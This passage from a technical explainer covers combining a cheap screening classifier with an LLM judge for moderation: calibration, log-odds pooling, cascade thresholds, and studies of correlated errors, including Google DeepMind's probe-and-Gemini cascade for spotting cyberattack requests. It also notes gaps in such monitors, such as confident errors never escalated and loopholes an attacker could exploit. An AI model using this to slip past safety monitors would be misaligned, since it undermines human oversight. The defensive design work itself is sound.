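| High, low | 1,280 | 320 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Low, high | 2,260 | 320 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Low, low | 96,360 | 1,280 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Summed over all the conversations, the averages give the correct total of 2,000, but they are too low in the first three rows and too high in the last. If the service flags every conversation with a probability of at least 10%, averaging would make it miss the 320 harmful conversations in the third row.

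Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. When both are 1, the average stays the same. When both are 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.78 and 0.30 becomes 0.22. They tried the method on rain forecasts from a statistical model and the US National Weather Service. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), a forecaster can estimate α, β and the weights together by maximum likelihood, and a later Bayesian extension was substantially better than the plain average in its tests.

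With a base rate of 2%, the two parameters need to differ. A curve with α = 2 and β = 2 would lower the first row's average from 0.25 to 0.16. With α = 2 and β = 10, the first row becomes 0.81, the third 0.15 and the fourth 0.013, all close to the correct values. But the second row becomes 0.70 when it should be 0.25, because weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the first two rows almost the same average and a smooth curve can't separate them enough. Different weights would help, but the sum of log likelihood ratios gets all four rows right without any fitting.

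Averaging forecasts has a long record of success even though, by the theorem, averages of calibrated forecasts are never calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, and shows that averaging tends to spread a forecast out. Many real forecasts are too narrow, meaning overconfident, so the extra spread corrects them. The same may happen with overconfident judges. When Tian and colleagues added up their judges' stated confidences, the calibration error was 10.4 points, compared with 11.8 for the best single judge, although accuracy also rose slightly, which may account for some of the improvement. Averaging raw scores can therefore be reasonable, but a team that calibrates them should stop averaging.

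### Averaging log-odds instead

Averaging log-odds is the two-outcome case of the *logarithmic pool*, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales these means to add up to 1. Statisticians have long compared it with the linear pool. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews many ways of merging experts' opinions, including these two.

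When new evidence arrives, the linear pool's result depends on whether the service updates the scores before or after combining them, while the logarithmic pool's result is the same either way, as long as its weights add up to 1. Conversation C had a score of 0.001 from the screen and 0.60 from the judge. Suppose a user then reports it, and reports are five times as common for harmful conversations as for harmless ones, whatever the scores. The linear pool gives 0.52 if the service averages the two scores and then multiplies the odds by 5, but 0.27 if it updates each score first and then averages. The logarithmic pool gives 0.04 both ways. A drawback of the logarithmic pool is that one scorer can completely overrule the other by returning a probability of exactly 0.

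With weights that add up to 1, a logarithmic pool still gives a result within the range of its inputs. For the probabilities 0.29 and 0.17, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.25, the same as the linear pool to two decimal places. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* calls such measures of central tendency inefficient. They cancel noise well when several people read the same evidence, but they can't add up different pieces of evidence.

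Researchers who study human forecasters partly fix this by pushing the average towards 0 or 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this helps. Near the ends of the scale, random error has more room to move a forecast towards 0.5 than away from it. Each forecaster is also rightly cautious about what they don't know, but the group knows more than any one member, so its forecast should be more extreme.

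Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive a version with a single parameter, a constant that multiplies the average log-odds. If the constant is 2, two forecasts of 0.70 combine to give 0.84. They use data from more than 1,300 experts.

The chat service can't copy this directly, because doubling its average log-odds would repeat the earlier mistake of counting the base rate twice. The equal-weight average of its two log-odds is −1.24, and doubling it gives −2.49, or a probability of 0.08. This pushes a low probability towards 0 even when it is far above the base rate. The service should instead multiply the distance from the base rate, which is the average log likelihood ratio. That average is 2.65, and doubling it before adding the base rate's log-odds of −3.89 gives a probability of 0.80. With a constant of 1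 instead of 2, the result would be 0.22. For two equally strong scorers, the constant depends on how much new evidence the second one adds, ranging from 1 if it only repeats the first to 2 if it is independent.

### The practice in speaker recognition

Speaker recognition systems compare two voice recordings and score how likely they are to come from the same person. The prior odds of a match vary widely between uses. A bank checking a customer's voice expects a match nearly every time, while an investigator searching thousands of recorded calls expects almost none. So it makes sense for the system to report a log likelihood ratio and for each user to add their own prior log-odds.

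In 2007 Niko Brümmer and his colleagues described how they combined the scores of quite different systems, which the field calls *fusion*, for an evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. They fitted a logistic regression to recordings whose speakers were known, then subtracted the log-odds of a match in the training data from the regression's output to get a log likelihood ratio. One regression therefore both calibrates the scores and combines them. The same subtraction removes −3.89 from the intercept of the invented service's rule in the previous section and leaves −3.125 + 1.5 × screen's score + 2.0 × judge's score.

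Later work refined the fit. Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, weight the training errors by a chosen prior, so that calibration is best where the application needs it. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) compares curves with the straight line. The choice can matter when the two classes' scores have different spreads.

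Speaker recognition is built around likelihood ratios, but its standard fusion method learns the weights from data instead of calibrating each system separately and adding the results with equal weight. Two systems that analyse the same recordings can easily make the same mistakes.

### When both scores repeat the same evidence

The screen and the judge read the same conversation too. Suppose both react mainly to violent words, and that among conversations the screen scored high, the judge is equally likely to give its high grade to harmless and harmful ones. The judge's grade then adds no information to the screen's score. The right probability is 0.29, but the sum gives 0.80 because it counts the violent words twice.

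The exact rule, which always holds, uses the judge's likelihood ratio among conversations with the same screen score:

log LR(both scores) = log LR(screen) + log LR(judge, given the screen's score).

Independence allows the service to ignore the words after the comma. Even perfect calibration doesn't make the scores independent, because it adjusts each score separately.

The two scores are more likely to overlap partly than to repeat each other completely. In the invented service, a conversation that scores 2.75 on the screen and 2.15 on the judge has likelihood ratios of 20 and 10. The correct rule still adds the two log likelihood ratios to the prior log-odds, but correlation between the scores lowers the weight on each log ratio, as it did in the logistic rule.

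| Within-class correlation | Weight on screen's log LR | Weight on judge's log LR | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.34 |

If the correlation were 0.5, a service that used the plain sum and automatically blocked conversations at a probability of 0.5 would wrongly block this one. Double counting affects the ranking much less. At the same correlation, the plain sum has an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.930 for the best weights. Double counting is therefore a serious problem if a service needs probabilities, but a minor one if it only needs a review queue.

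Supporters of the calibration view can reply by fitting the weights:

log-odds of harm = c + w₁ × log LR(screen) + w₂ × log LR(judge).

This is the logistic rule again, with inputs that are easier to interpret. Weights near 1 and 1 mean that the scores provide separate evidence, while weights near 1 and 0 mean that the judge adds almost nothing to the screen. With few labels, the service can penalise distance from 1 and 1, just as a team can pull weights towards equality.

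Calibrating first doesn't always change the result. If the service uses Platt scaling on both scores and then fits w₁ and w₂ without a penalty, it gets the same rule as a single regression on the scores' log-odds, because Platt scaling is linear in the log-odds and a weighted sum of linear functions is also linear. Calibration makes a difference when one of the maps is curved or stepped. For a judge with six combinations of verdict and confidence, the regression can then use six measured likelihood ratios, one for each combination, with a single shared weight. The service should measure those ratios on different labels from those used to fit the weights, or the judge will look more reliable than it is.

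Separate calibration can also use labels that a joint regression can't. If the service has 3,000 old labels with only the screen's score and 300 new ones with only the judge's, it can calibrate each score and add the evidence, even though no labelled conversation has both scores. But those labels don't show how much the evidence from the two scores overlaps, so the service would have to assume independence or guess at a discount until it has labelled some conversations that have both scores.

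## The case for sending only some items to the judge

All the rules so far need a judge's score for every conversation they rank. For the invented service that means 100,000 readings, although 98,000 of the conversations are harmless and the screen gives most of those a low score. People who hold the fourth view would send a conversation to the judge only when the judge's answer could change the decision. The screen's score then determines which conversations the judge reads, and the service has to choose thresholds instead of weights.

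### Two thresholds

The usual rule has a lower and an upper threshold. The service clears conversations that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the judge, whose verdict is final. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a cascade built at Google DeepMind. The video platform's cascade has only a lower threshold.

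Where the thresholds should go depends on what mistakes and readings cost. Suppose that wrongly flagging a conversation costs 1, missing a harmful one costs 9, as before, and a reading by the judge costs c. The judge flags a share T of the harmful conversations it reads and a share F of the harmless ones. If the screen's calibrated probability of harm is p, the service has three options:

| Action | Expected cost |
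|---|---|
| Clear | 9p |
| Flag | 1 − p |
| Ask the judge | c + 9p(1 − T) + (1 − p)F |

The service should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. When p is very low, clearing the conversation has almost no expected loss, so asking the judge can't reduce it enough to justify the call. When p is high, flagging has a low expected loss, and the judge might wrongly clear a harmful conversation. If asking the judge is ever the best option, it is for a range of p between these extremes, and the two thresholds are the ends of that range.

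In the invented service, a judge with a cutoff of 2 flags 50% of harmful conversations and 2.3% of harmless ones. If each reading costs 0.05 and the two scores are uncorrelated within each class, the judge should read only conversations whose probability of harm is between 1.6% and 17%, which corresponds to screen scores of 0.60 to 2.28.

Without a judge, the service would flag conversations with at least a 10% probability of being harmful, which corresponds to a screen score of 1.88. The best band of scores to send to the judge extends 1.28 below that threshold but only 0.40 above it, unlike the symmetric band of a simpler design. It is asymmetric because this judge misses half of the harmful conversations it reads. At a probability of 30%, flagging has an expected loss of 0.70 and asking the judge has one of about 1.42, so the service should flag without asking.

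| Rule | Conversations judged | Harmful found | Wrongly flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,230 | 16,230 |
| Screen alone | 0 | 700 | 2,950 | 14,610 |
| Best symmetric band | 21,100 | 825 | 620 | 12,250 |
| Best pair of thresholds | 26,900 | 1,030 | 1,680 | 11,740 |

A symmetric band would be best only if the judge's two error rates, the costs and the screen's scale happened to balance. A judge that caught most harmful conversations but raised many false alarms would need a band that extended to higher scores. If the service can also move the judge's cutoff, it should choose that cutoff and the band's two edges together.

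If the number of readings is fixed, the service raises c until the band contains only as many conversations as the judge can read. For 5,000 readings, c is about 0.25, the band runs from 6% to 13%, and the total loss from errors is about 12,950. If the service instead used those readings on the conversations the screen scored highest and cleared all the others, the loss would be about 14,380. This second plan uses many readings on conversations that the service could have flagged without one, although it would suit a service that never flags anything without a reading.

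The operators of a real service don't know the two bell curves, so they need labelled validation conversations with both the screen's score and the judge's verdict. They can try many pairs of thresholds on this set, add up the loss each pair would have caused, and keep the pair with the lowest total loss that fits the budget. If the set contains extra harmful conversations, they have to reweight them to match the real base rate, or the band will be too low.

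### The ceiling on recall

*Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful conversations that a system finds. In a cascade, recall can't exceed the share of harmful conversations that score above the lower threshold. The table shows this maximum for the invented service.

| Share of all conversations above the lower threshold | Lower threshold | Harmful conversations above it |
|---|---|---|
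| 5% | 1.72 | 41% |
| 10% | 1.34 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 73% |
| 42% | 0.22 | 90% |
| 57% | −0.15 | 95% |

If the service sends the judge only the 5% of conversations that the classifier scores highest, 1,175 of the 2,000 harmful conversations never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge would find only 825. No weighting of the two scores can recover the others, because the judge hasn't scored them. When both the classifier and the judge score every conversation, the best weights put about 1,510 harmful conversations in the top 5,000, but the judge has to read all 100,000.

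To keep 90% of harmful conversations, the service has to send about 42% of its traffic to the judge. This cuts the judge's reading by more than half, but falls well short of the 95% cut that a 5% budget would give. A better screen would help more than a better judge. With a separation of 2.5 instead of 1.5, the screen could keep 90% of harmful conversations by passing on about 13% of the traffic.

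A team can easily overlook this ceiling if it measures the judge's recall only on the conversations that reach it. In the example, a judge could find 95% of the harmful conversations in the top 5%, and the whole system would still find only 39% of all harmful conversations.

### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues want to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their screen is a low-compute probe of Gemini's activations, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude. Their judge is a second Gemini model that is prompted to detect these requests and returns a verdict but no score. When the probe is uncertain, the judge's verdict replaces the probe's.

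The researchers chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on several datasets. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They wanted the system to almost never flag ordinary users, but they could accept some false alarms on the security questions.

These weights apply to error rates, not to single mistakes. If the chat service copied them and treated all its harmless conversations as ordinary traffic, one wrongly flagged conversation would count 50/98,000 and one missed harmful conversation would count 5/2,000. A miss would therefore count about five times as much as a false alarm, even though the miss rate has a tenth of the false-alarm rate's weight. A team that copies the weights without noticing this would choose the wrong thresholds.

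The weight given to missed attacks also affects which scorer looks better. With a weight of 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe had 2.64%. In an earlier version with a weight of 1, the probe had 0.88% and Flash had 1.32%.

To find the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the judge, then remove the least useful calls. They can remove calls at the bottom, by using the probe alone to clear the lowest-scoring prompts, or at the top, by using it alone to flag the highest-scoring ones. They calculate how much the weighted error changes per call saved at each end, and repeatedly choose the end with the smaller increase. This produces a good pair of thresholds for every budget without searching all possible pairs. They also tried a symmetric band, which they called simple but suboptimal.

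When a budget falls between two good pairs, the system could choose between them at random for each prompt, but an attacker could then repeat a request until the system chose the more lenient pair. The setting with the lowest error needs no randomness.

The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade of the probe and Flash beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. These two figures come from different parts of the paper and may describe different settings. Sending 8% of prompts would normally cost at least 8% (about one-twelfth) as much as sending all of them, unless the prompts sent were much shorter than average.

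The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap at most settings, and the researchers warn against relying on the apparent order. They also plotted the curves by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it is. The saving is much better supported, and it would make the cascade attractive even if it only matched Flash's accuracy.

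### When sending more makes the results worse

Kramár and colleagues found that sending more prompts to the judge reduced their cascades' error up to a point, then increased it. This can happen even when the judge is better overall. A cascade first sends the cases where the screen is least reliable, but as it sends more, it starts to include cases that the screen would have got right and the judge may get wrong.

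*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) found the same pattern with hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by language models. The study tested models that return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing an explanation. For each type of error, the most accurate of these models judged the cases first and passed the ones it was least confident about to a weaker model, which could pass some on to a third. The researchers tried passing on 0% to 50% of cases at each stage. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives.

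| Type of error | Best single model | Best cascade | Share the first model sent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 82.2% | 30% |
| Invents facts or overclaims | 82.7% | 84.6% | 20% |
| Conflicts with the source text | 82.7% | 84.6% | 20% |
| Breaks an instruction | 71.1% | 71.8% | 10% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |

For the first three types, accuracy fell when the first model sent on much more than the best share. For answers that contradict themselves, sending on any cases at all reduced accuracy. The researchers chose these shares on the same cases they used to measure accuracy, but choosing them on separate cases lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

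This study is a limited guide for the chat service because it sent cases from the strongest model to weaker ones, which makes a decline less surprising. The service would send them from a cheap screen to a judge that is usually better. But the study does show that low confidence in the first model justifies consulting a second only if the second is more accurate on those particular cases.

Sending only uncertain cases to the judge also misses confident mistakes. Among the five models that Liu and colleagues tested, between 10% and 47% of errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Most cascades would never send these errors to a second model.

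Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, works out when a cascade gains from a score like this. Suppose the first model is right with probability π₁ and the second with probability π₂. Let A₁ be the chance that the score ranks a case the first model gets right above one it gets wrong, and let A₂ be the same chance for the second model. Compared with sending the same number of cases at random, and averaged over every share from 0% to 100%, the gain in accuracy is

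π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½).

For example, suppose the first model is right 80% of the time, the second 90%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the second model's mistakes, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.16 × 0.3, or 4.8 percentage points. If the first model's uncertain cases are mainly ones that are hard for both models, A₂ might be 0.7 and the gain falls to 3.0 points. The cascade then uses many of its calls to the second model on cases which that model also gets wrong.

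Bouchard tested question-answering cascades, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine ways of deciding when to pass a question to the next model. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. The chat service therefore has little reason to put a medium-sized judge between its screen and its main judge, although results from question answering might not carry over fully to moderation.

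He also shows that at the best thresholds, one more unit of spending raises expected accuracy by the same amount at every threshold. The same is true of the band in the invented service, where a reading at either edge reduces the expected cost of errors by exactly its price.

A cascade also needs a first score that varies. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) studied 2,100 decisions from Khan Academy assessments about whether high-school students had explained their mathematics correctly. For each decision, a small model gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, and a larger model took over when the confidence was low. Burleigh measured agreement with human experts using *kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

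The best cascade, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.802, compared with 0.783 for Haiku alone and 0.819 for Opus alone. It closed about half the gap and cost 76% less than Opus. A small Gemini model gave only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100, and no threshold made its cascade as accurate as the larger model. The chat service's screen would have the same problem if it gave nearly every conversation the same score.

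### Thresholds from an error budget

A team may prefer to promise that at most 5% of decisions will be wrong rather than assign a numerical penalty to every kind of mistake. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) tries to turn such a promise directly into thresholds for models that answer multiple-choice questions. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

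1. The team chooses an error budget, α, such as 10%.
2. It asks each model the same question 16 times. An answer's score is the share of attempts that did not choose it, so a popular answer has a low score.
3. It does this for n labelled questions and lists the score of the correct answer to each. With 200 questions and α at 10%, the threshold is the 181st lowest score in the list.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise the question goes to the next model.

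Suppose a model chooses A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Each answer's score is one minus its share of the 16 choices, which gives 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, only A scores low enough to keep, so the cascade accepts it. With a threshold of 0.8, both A and B are kept, so the cascade sends the item to the larger model.

For a single model, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, whatever the model's scores look like. This guarantee requires the labelled and new questions to be *exchangeable*, which in practice means they come from the same source in no particular order. It no longer holds if users change what they ask.

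The guarantee is also weaker for a cascade than for one model. With two models, Dou and colleagues can prove only that the cascade accepts a wrong answer at most 2α of the time, or 20% here. The bound is α only if a model's answer sets are still reliable on the questions where the cascade stops, which they did not check directly. When even the last model's set has more than one answer, the cascade returns the most popular one with no guarantee.

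With α at 10%, the sets missed the right answer for fewer than 10% of questions on six of eight benchmarks with Llama models, and for none on four of those six. The miss rates on the other two were 12.4% and 13.0%. The method was more accurate than the best simple threshold in 49 of 72 comparisons, but the researchers used the test questions to choose the best settings for both methods, so those gains don't show what a team would get with settings chosen in advance.

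The chat service couldn't safely use an overall error budget, because only 2% of its decisions would be wrong even if it cleared every conversation. If it applied the method to the screen's calibrated probabilities with a budget of 5%, the screen would clear every conversation with a probability of harm below about 10%. That would include about 1,290 of the 2,000 harmful conversations, and the error rate would still be within the budget. With only two possible answers, the method also sends the judge a band that is symmetric around 50%, here from about 10% to 90%.

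Separate error limits for the two classes would avoid this. The service could set the lower threshold so that at most 10% of harmful conversations fall below it, and the upper one so that at most 1% of harmless conversations exceed it. In the invented service, the thresholds would be 0.22 and 2.33, and the judge would read about 41% of all conversations. The limit on missed harm again determines most of the judge's workload.

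### The screen's score after the judge has answered

The DeepMind cascade discards the probe's score once the judge returns a verdict. Anthropic's production system instead averages the two scores for the exchanges its probe sends to the judge. The invented service can show how much the discarded score would have helped.

Suppose the judge scores the top 5%, which contain 825 harmful conversations and about 4,180 harmless ones, and human reviewers have time for 1,000 of these. Reviewers find about 620 harmful conversations if the service ranks them by the judge's score alone, and about 640 if it uses the best combination of both scores. The gain is small but requires no extra scoring, because the service already has the screen's score.

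The difference matters more for single conversations. Among the top 5%, conversations that the judge scores 2 have an average probability of harm of 0.59. Including the screen's score changes the estimate to 0.42 for a conversation that scored 1.8 on the screen and 0.79 for one that scored 2.9. A service that automatically blocks conversations at 0.5 would block both using the judge's score alone, but only the second if it kept the screen's score.

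The screen looks much less useful among these conversations than among all 100,000. Its AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.68 because its scores vary less. Their standard deviation is 1.02 over all the conversations but only 0.42 in the top 5%, where every score is above 1.72. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Removing most of the variation in a score weakens its correlation with other variables, which is why height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

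The screen's score still deserves weight for the conversations sent to the judge. The logistic rule for all conversations, with weights of 1.5 for the screen and 2.0 for the judge, remains correct for these because they were selected only by the screen's score, which the rule already includes. Conversations with a given pair of scores therefore have the same probability of harm among those sent on as among all conversations.

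Other rules do fail after the selection:

- **Calibration of the judge alone.** Among all conversations, a judge's score of 2 means a probability of 0.13. In the top 5% it means 0.59, because 16.5% of those conversations are harmful instead of 2%. A calibration curve from a random sample would be badly wrong here.
- **Standardised equal weights.** If the service standardises both scores on the top 5% and adds them, it divides the screen's score by 0.42 and the judge's by 1.25. This gives a point from the screen about three times the weight of a point from the judge, when the best ratio is 0.75.
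- **Measured correlations.** If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5 among all harmless conversations, it would be only about 0.2 among the harmless ones in the top 5%. A team that looked only there would think that the scorers overlap much less than they do.
- **A straight line fitted to a curve.** If the real log-odds bend, a regression on all the conversations mostly follows the low-scoring majority. It can then be wrong in the narrow band where the service uses it.

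It is therefore safer to fit and test the combined rule on conversations like those the judge will read. The service needs a separate rule for conversations without a judge's score. In the example, this rule is −5.02 + 1.5 × the screen's score, which includes the base rate and the screen's evidence.

Keeping one rule and entering 0 for a missing judge's score makes the estimated probability of harm too low, because a score of 0 is evidence that a conversation is harmless and a missing score is not. For a conversation that scores 1.5 on the screen, this gives a probability of 0.8%, when the correct figure is 5.9%.

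## Do the screen and the judge make different mistakes?

Most of the gain calculations so far assume that the screen's and judge's scores are uncorrelated within each class. If the judge overrates the same harmless conversations as the screen and misses the same harmful ones, the judge's score adds less, and with enough overlap it adds nothing.

### Why the overall correlation misleads

A team can check whether the screen and the judge make the same mistakes by correlating their scores separately among harmful conversations and among harmless ones. A correlation over the whole test set also includes agreement that comes from both being right, since two good scorers will both give harmful conversations high scores and harmless ones low scores.

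In the invented service, if π is the share of harmful conversations in the test set, the covariance of the two scores over the whole set is

r + π(1 − π) × 1.5 × 2.0.

The second term comes entirely from the scorers' skill. On a test set that is half harmful, the overall correlation is 0.42 even when the mistakes are unrelated (r = 0), and 0.71 when r is 0.5. On the service's real traffic, which is 2% harmful, the figures are 0.06 and 0.53, because nearly all conversations belong to one class. The overall correlation is therefore most misleading on balanced test sets, which are popular because they contain plenty of positives.

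### The example at four correlations

To see what the screen adds, compare only conversations with the same judge's score, say 2. A harmless conversation with that score is 2 points above the harmless average, so if the scores are correlated, the screen has probably overrated it too, by 2r points on average. A harmful conversation with that score is exactly average, and the screen gives it 1.5 on average. The gap between them is 1.5 − 2.0r. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation left in the screen's score gives the separation that the screen adds:

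added separation = (1.5 − 2.0r) / √(1 − r²).

With the best weights, the combined separation is √(2.0² + added separation²). The table also shows the weights the service copied, 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge.

| Within-class correlation | Best weights (screen, judge) | Added separation | Combined separation | Harmful found in top 5,000 | Separation with 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
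| 0 | 1.50, 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 | about 1,510 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67, 1.67 | 0.58 | 2.08 | about 1,240 | 1.86 |
| 0.75 | 0, 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | about 1,190 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | −1.58, 3.42 | −0.69 | 2.12 | about 1,270 | 1.69 |

The screen helps reviewers find about 320 more harmful conversations than the judge alone when the correlation is 0, but fewer than 60 more when it is 0.5. The copied weights do worse than the judge alone once the correlation passes 0.24, and equal weights do worse once it passes 0.53.

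The screen adds nothing at a correlation of 0.75 because 0.75 is the ratio of its separation to the judge's (1.5 to 2.0). For two equally strong scorers the ratio is 1, so each adds something at any correlation below 1. The closer two scorers are in strength, the more correlated they can be before the weaker one adds nothing. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study, reports a similar pattern from a simulation but doesn't print the results. The gain from a linear combination of test measurements shrank as their correlation rose and was small at 0.7 and above.

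### Negative weights

At a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for the screen is negative, so for a given judge score, a higher screen score makes a conversation less suspicious. Suppose swearing raises both scores too much, and little else raises the screen's. When the judge's score is high, a high screen score suggests that swearing explains it, while a low one suggests that something else does. If the judge gives two conversations a 2, the probability of harm is 6% for the one the screen scores at 2.2 and 23% for the one it scores at 1.2.

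This gain depends on knowing the correlation almost exactly. If the service uses the weights for a correlation of 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.85, the gain disappears. If the true correlation is 0.8, the separation falls to 1.90, which is lower than the judge's alone. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) studies the same problem in forecasting. It finds that negative weights arise when the combined forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that estimates of the weights then vary widely. It considers the usual practice of replacing negative weights with 0 useful but not optimal.

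If the chat service sets the screen's weight to 0 and uses the judge alone, it loses only 0.12 of the separation at a correlation of 0.9. This also removes a loophole, since a negative weight would let users look safer by adding words that raise the screen's score. A team should keep a negative weight only if it improves results on new labels and has an explanation, such as the swearing. If the weight is negative but the within-class correlation is low, one of the scores probably runs in the wrong direction.

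### Two classifiers and three judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the mistakes of real screens and judges overlap. They tested two models that, like a screen, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These were Jev, which also appeared in the prompt injection tests, and Perplexity's Decider, which they added in October 2026. They compared both with three cheaper language models acting as judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

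Every model assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The researchers took them from seven public benchmarks with human judgments and divided them into nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and for chatbot replies about health. The other seven mostly used graded scales, for learners' essays, dialogues and long answers. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers but weren't consistently better. In 27 comparisons of accuracy, Jev was significantly ahead in four and behind in four, while the Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five.

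The researchers then took each classifier's 12 most confident errors on each graded panel, 84 in all, and checked how often the three judges gave the same wrong answer. Some answers would match by chance. If a judge gives the lowest grade to 40% of the essays that people graded one step higher, it will repeat about 40% of another model's mistakes of that kind. The expected figures in the table are therefore based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label. Comparing texts within the same class avoids the problem with overall correlations.

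| Classifier's confident errors | Judges | Repeated | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, graded panels | Cheaper | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Jev, graded panels | More expensive | 94.8% | 52.0% |
| Decider, graded panels | Cheaper | 86.5% | 47.9% |
| Decider, graded panels | More expensive | 79.8% | 47.8% |
| Jev, health replies | Cheaper | 88.9% | 27.8% |
| Decider, health replies | Cheaper | 44.4% | 24.8% |

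More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of Jev's errors as the cheaper models did, so paying for a better judge didn't remove the overlap.

The health panel is closest to the chat service because its criteria have yes-or-no answers. The researchers used 12 errors per classifier for this panel, six false positives and six false negatives. The judges repeated the Decider's mistake in 13 of 18 verdicts on its false positives, but in only 3 of 18 on its false negatives. These samples are tiny, but they show why a team should measure overlap separately for false positives and false negatives.

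Confident errors are also an extreme sample. The judges repeated 55.8% of all 92 errors that Jev made on the health panel, compared with an expected 27.5%. A judge could therefore correct many of the less confident errors.

### What the overlap did to cascades and juries

Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades in which a classifier kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to a judge. Such a cascade and its judge give identical verdicts on everything passed on, so they can differ only on what the classifier keeps:

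cascade's accuracy − judge's accuracy = share kept × (classifier's accuracy on kept items − judge's accuracy on them).

On a panel of AI assistants' replies, one cascade had Jev decide 85.5% of the pairs and pass the rest to Gemini. On those passed to Gemini, Gemini alone was right 16 times and Jev alone once, so the cascade did better than Jev. It could do better than Gemini only on the pairs Jev decided, since it used Gemini's answers for the rest. Jev was right on 54.5% of the pairs it decided, and Gemini would have been right on 56.1% of them. Overall, the cascade scored 52.8%, below Gemini's 54.3%.

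With the cheaper judges, no cascade beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose its threshold on the test data. When they chose thresholds on separate data in the main test, cascades starting with Jev gained at most 1.5 points and trailed the best single model on six of the nine panels. Cascades starting with the Decider had a different limitation, because a version of the Decider was already the best single model on six panels.

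The savings were much larger. On seven panels, a cascade starting with Jev roughly matched the best language model's accuracy at less than half the cost. The overlap in mistakes helps, because keeping the classifier's verdict loses little accuracy when the judge would have made the same mistake.

The median verdict of the three-judge jury never beat the most accurate single model, and on the essays it was 12.8 points worse. Adding Jev as a fourth member never helped significantly. The three-judge median matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

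These results are strong evidence that a threshold or a vote won't raise accuracy much, but weaker evidence about a fitted weighted sum, because the judges returned verdicts without probabilities and the researchers didn't fit a second model to them. There was also room for improvement. On one dialogue panel, the most accurate of Jev and the three judges was wrong on 39.4% of the graded pairs, but all four were wrong on the same pair only 24.0% of the time.

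Labels can also correct a mistake that every scorer shares, which a vote among the scorers cannot fix. Jev and all three judges graded the essays lower than people did. Adding one level to every grade increased Gemini's accuracy from 29.8% to 59.6%, although the researchers chose that correction using the same essays they tested it on.

### How common shared mistakes are

Other models' mistakes overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Among the 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even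 when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

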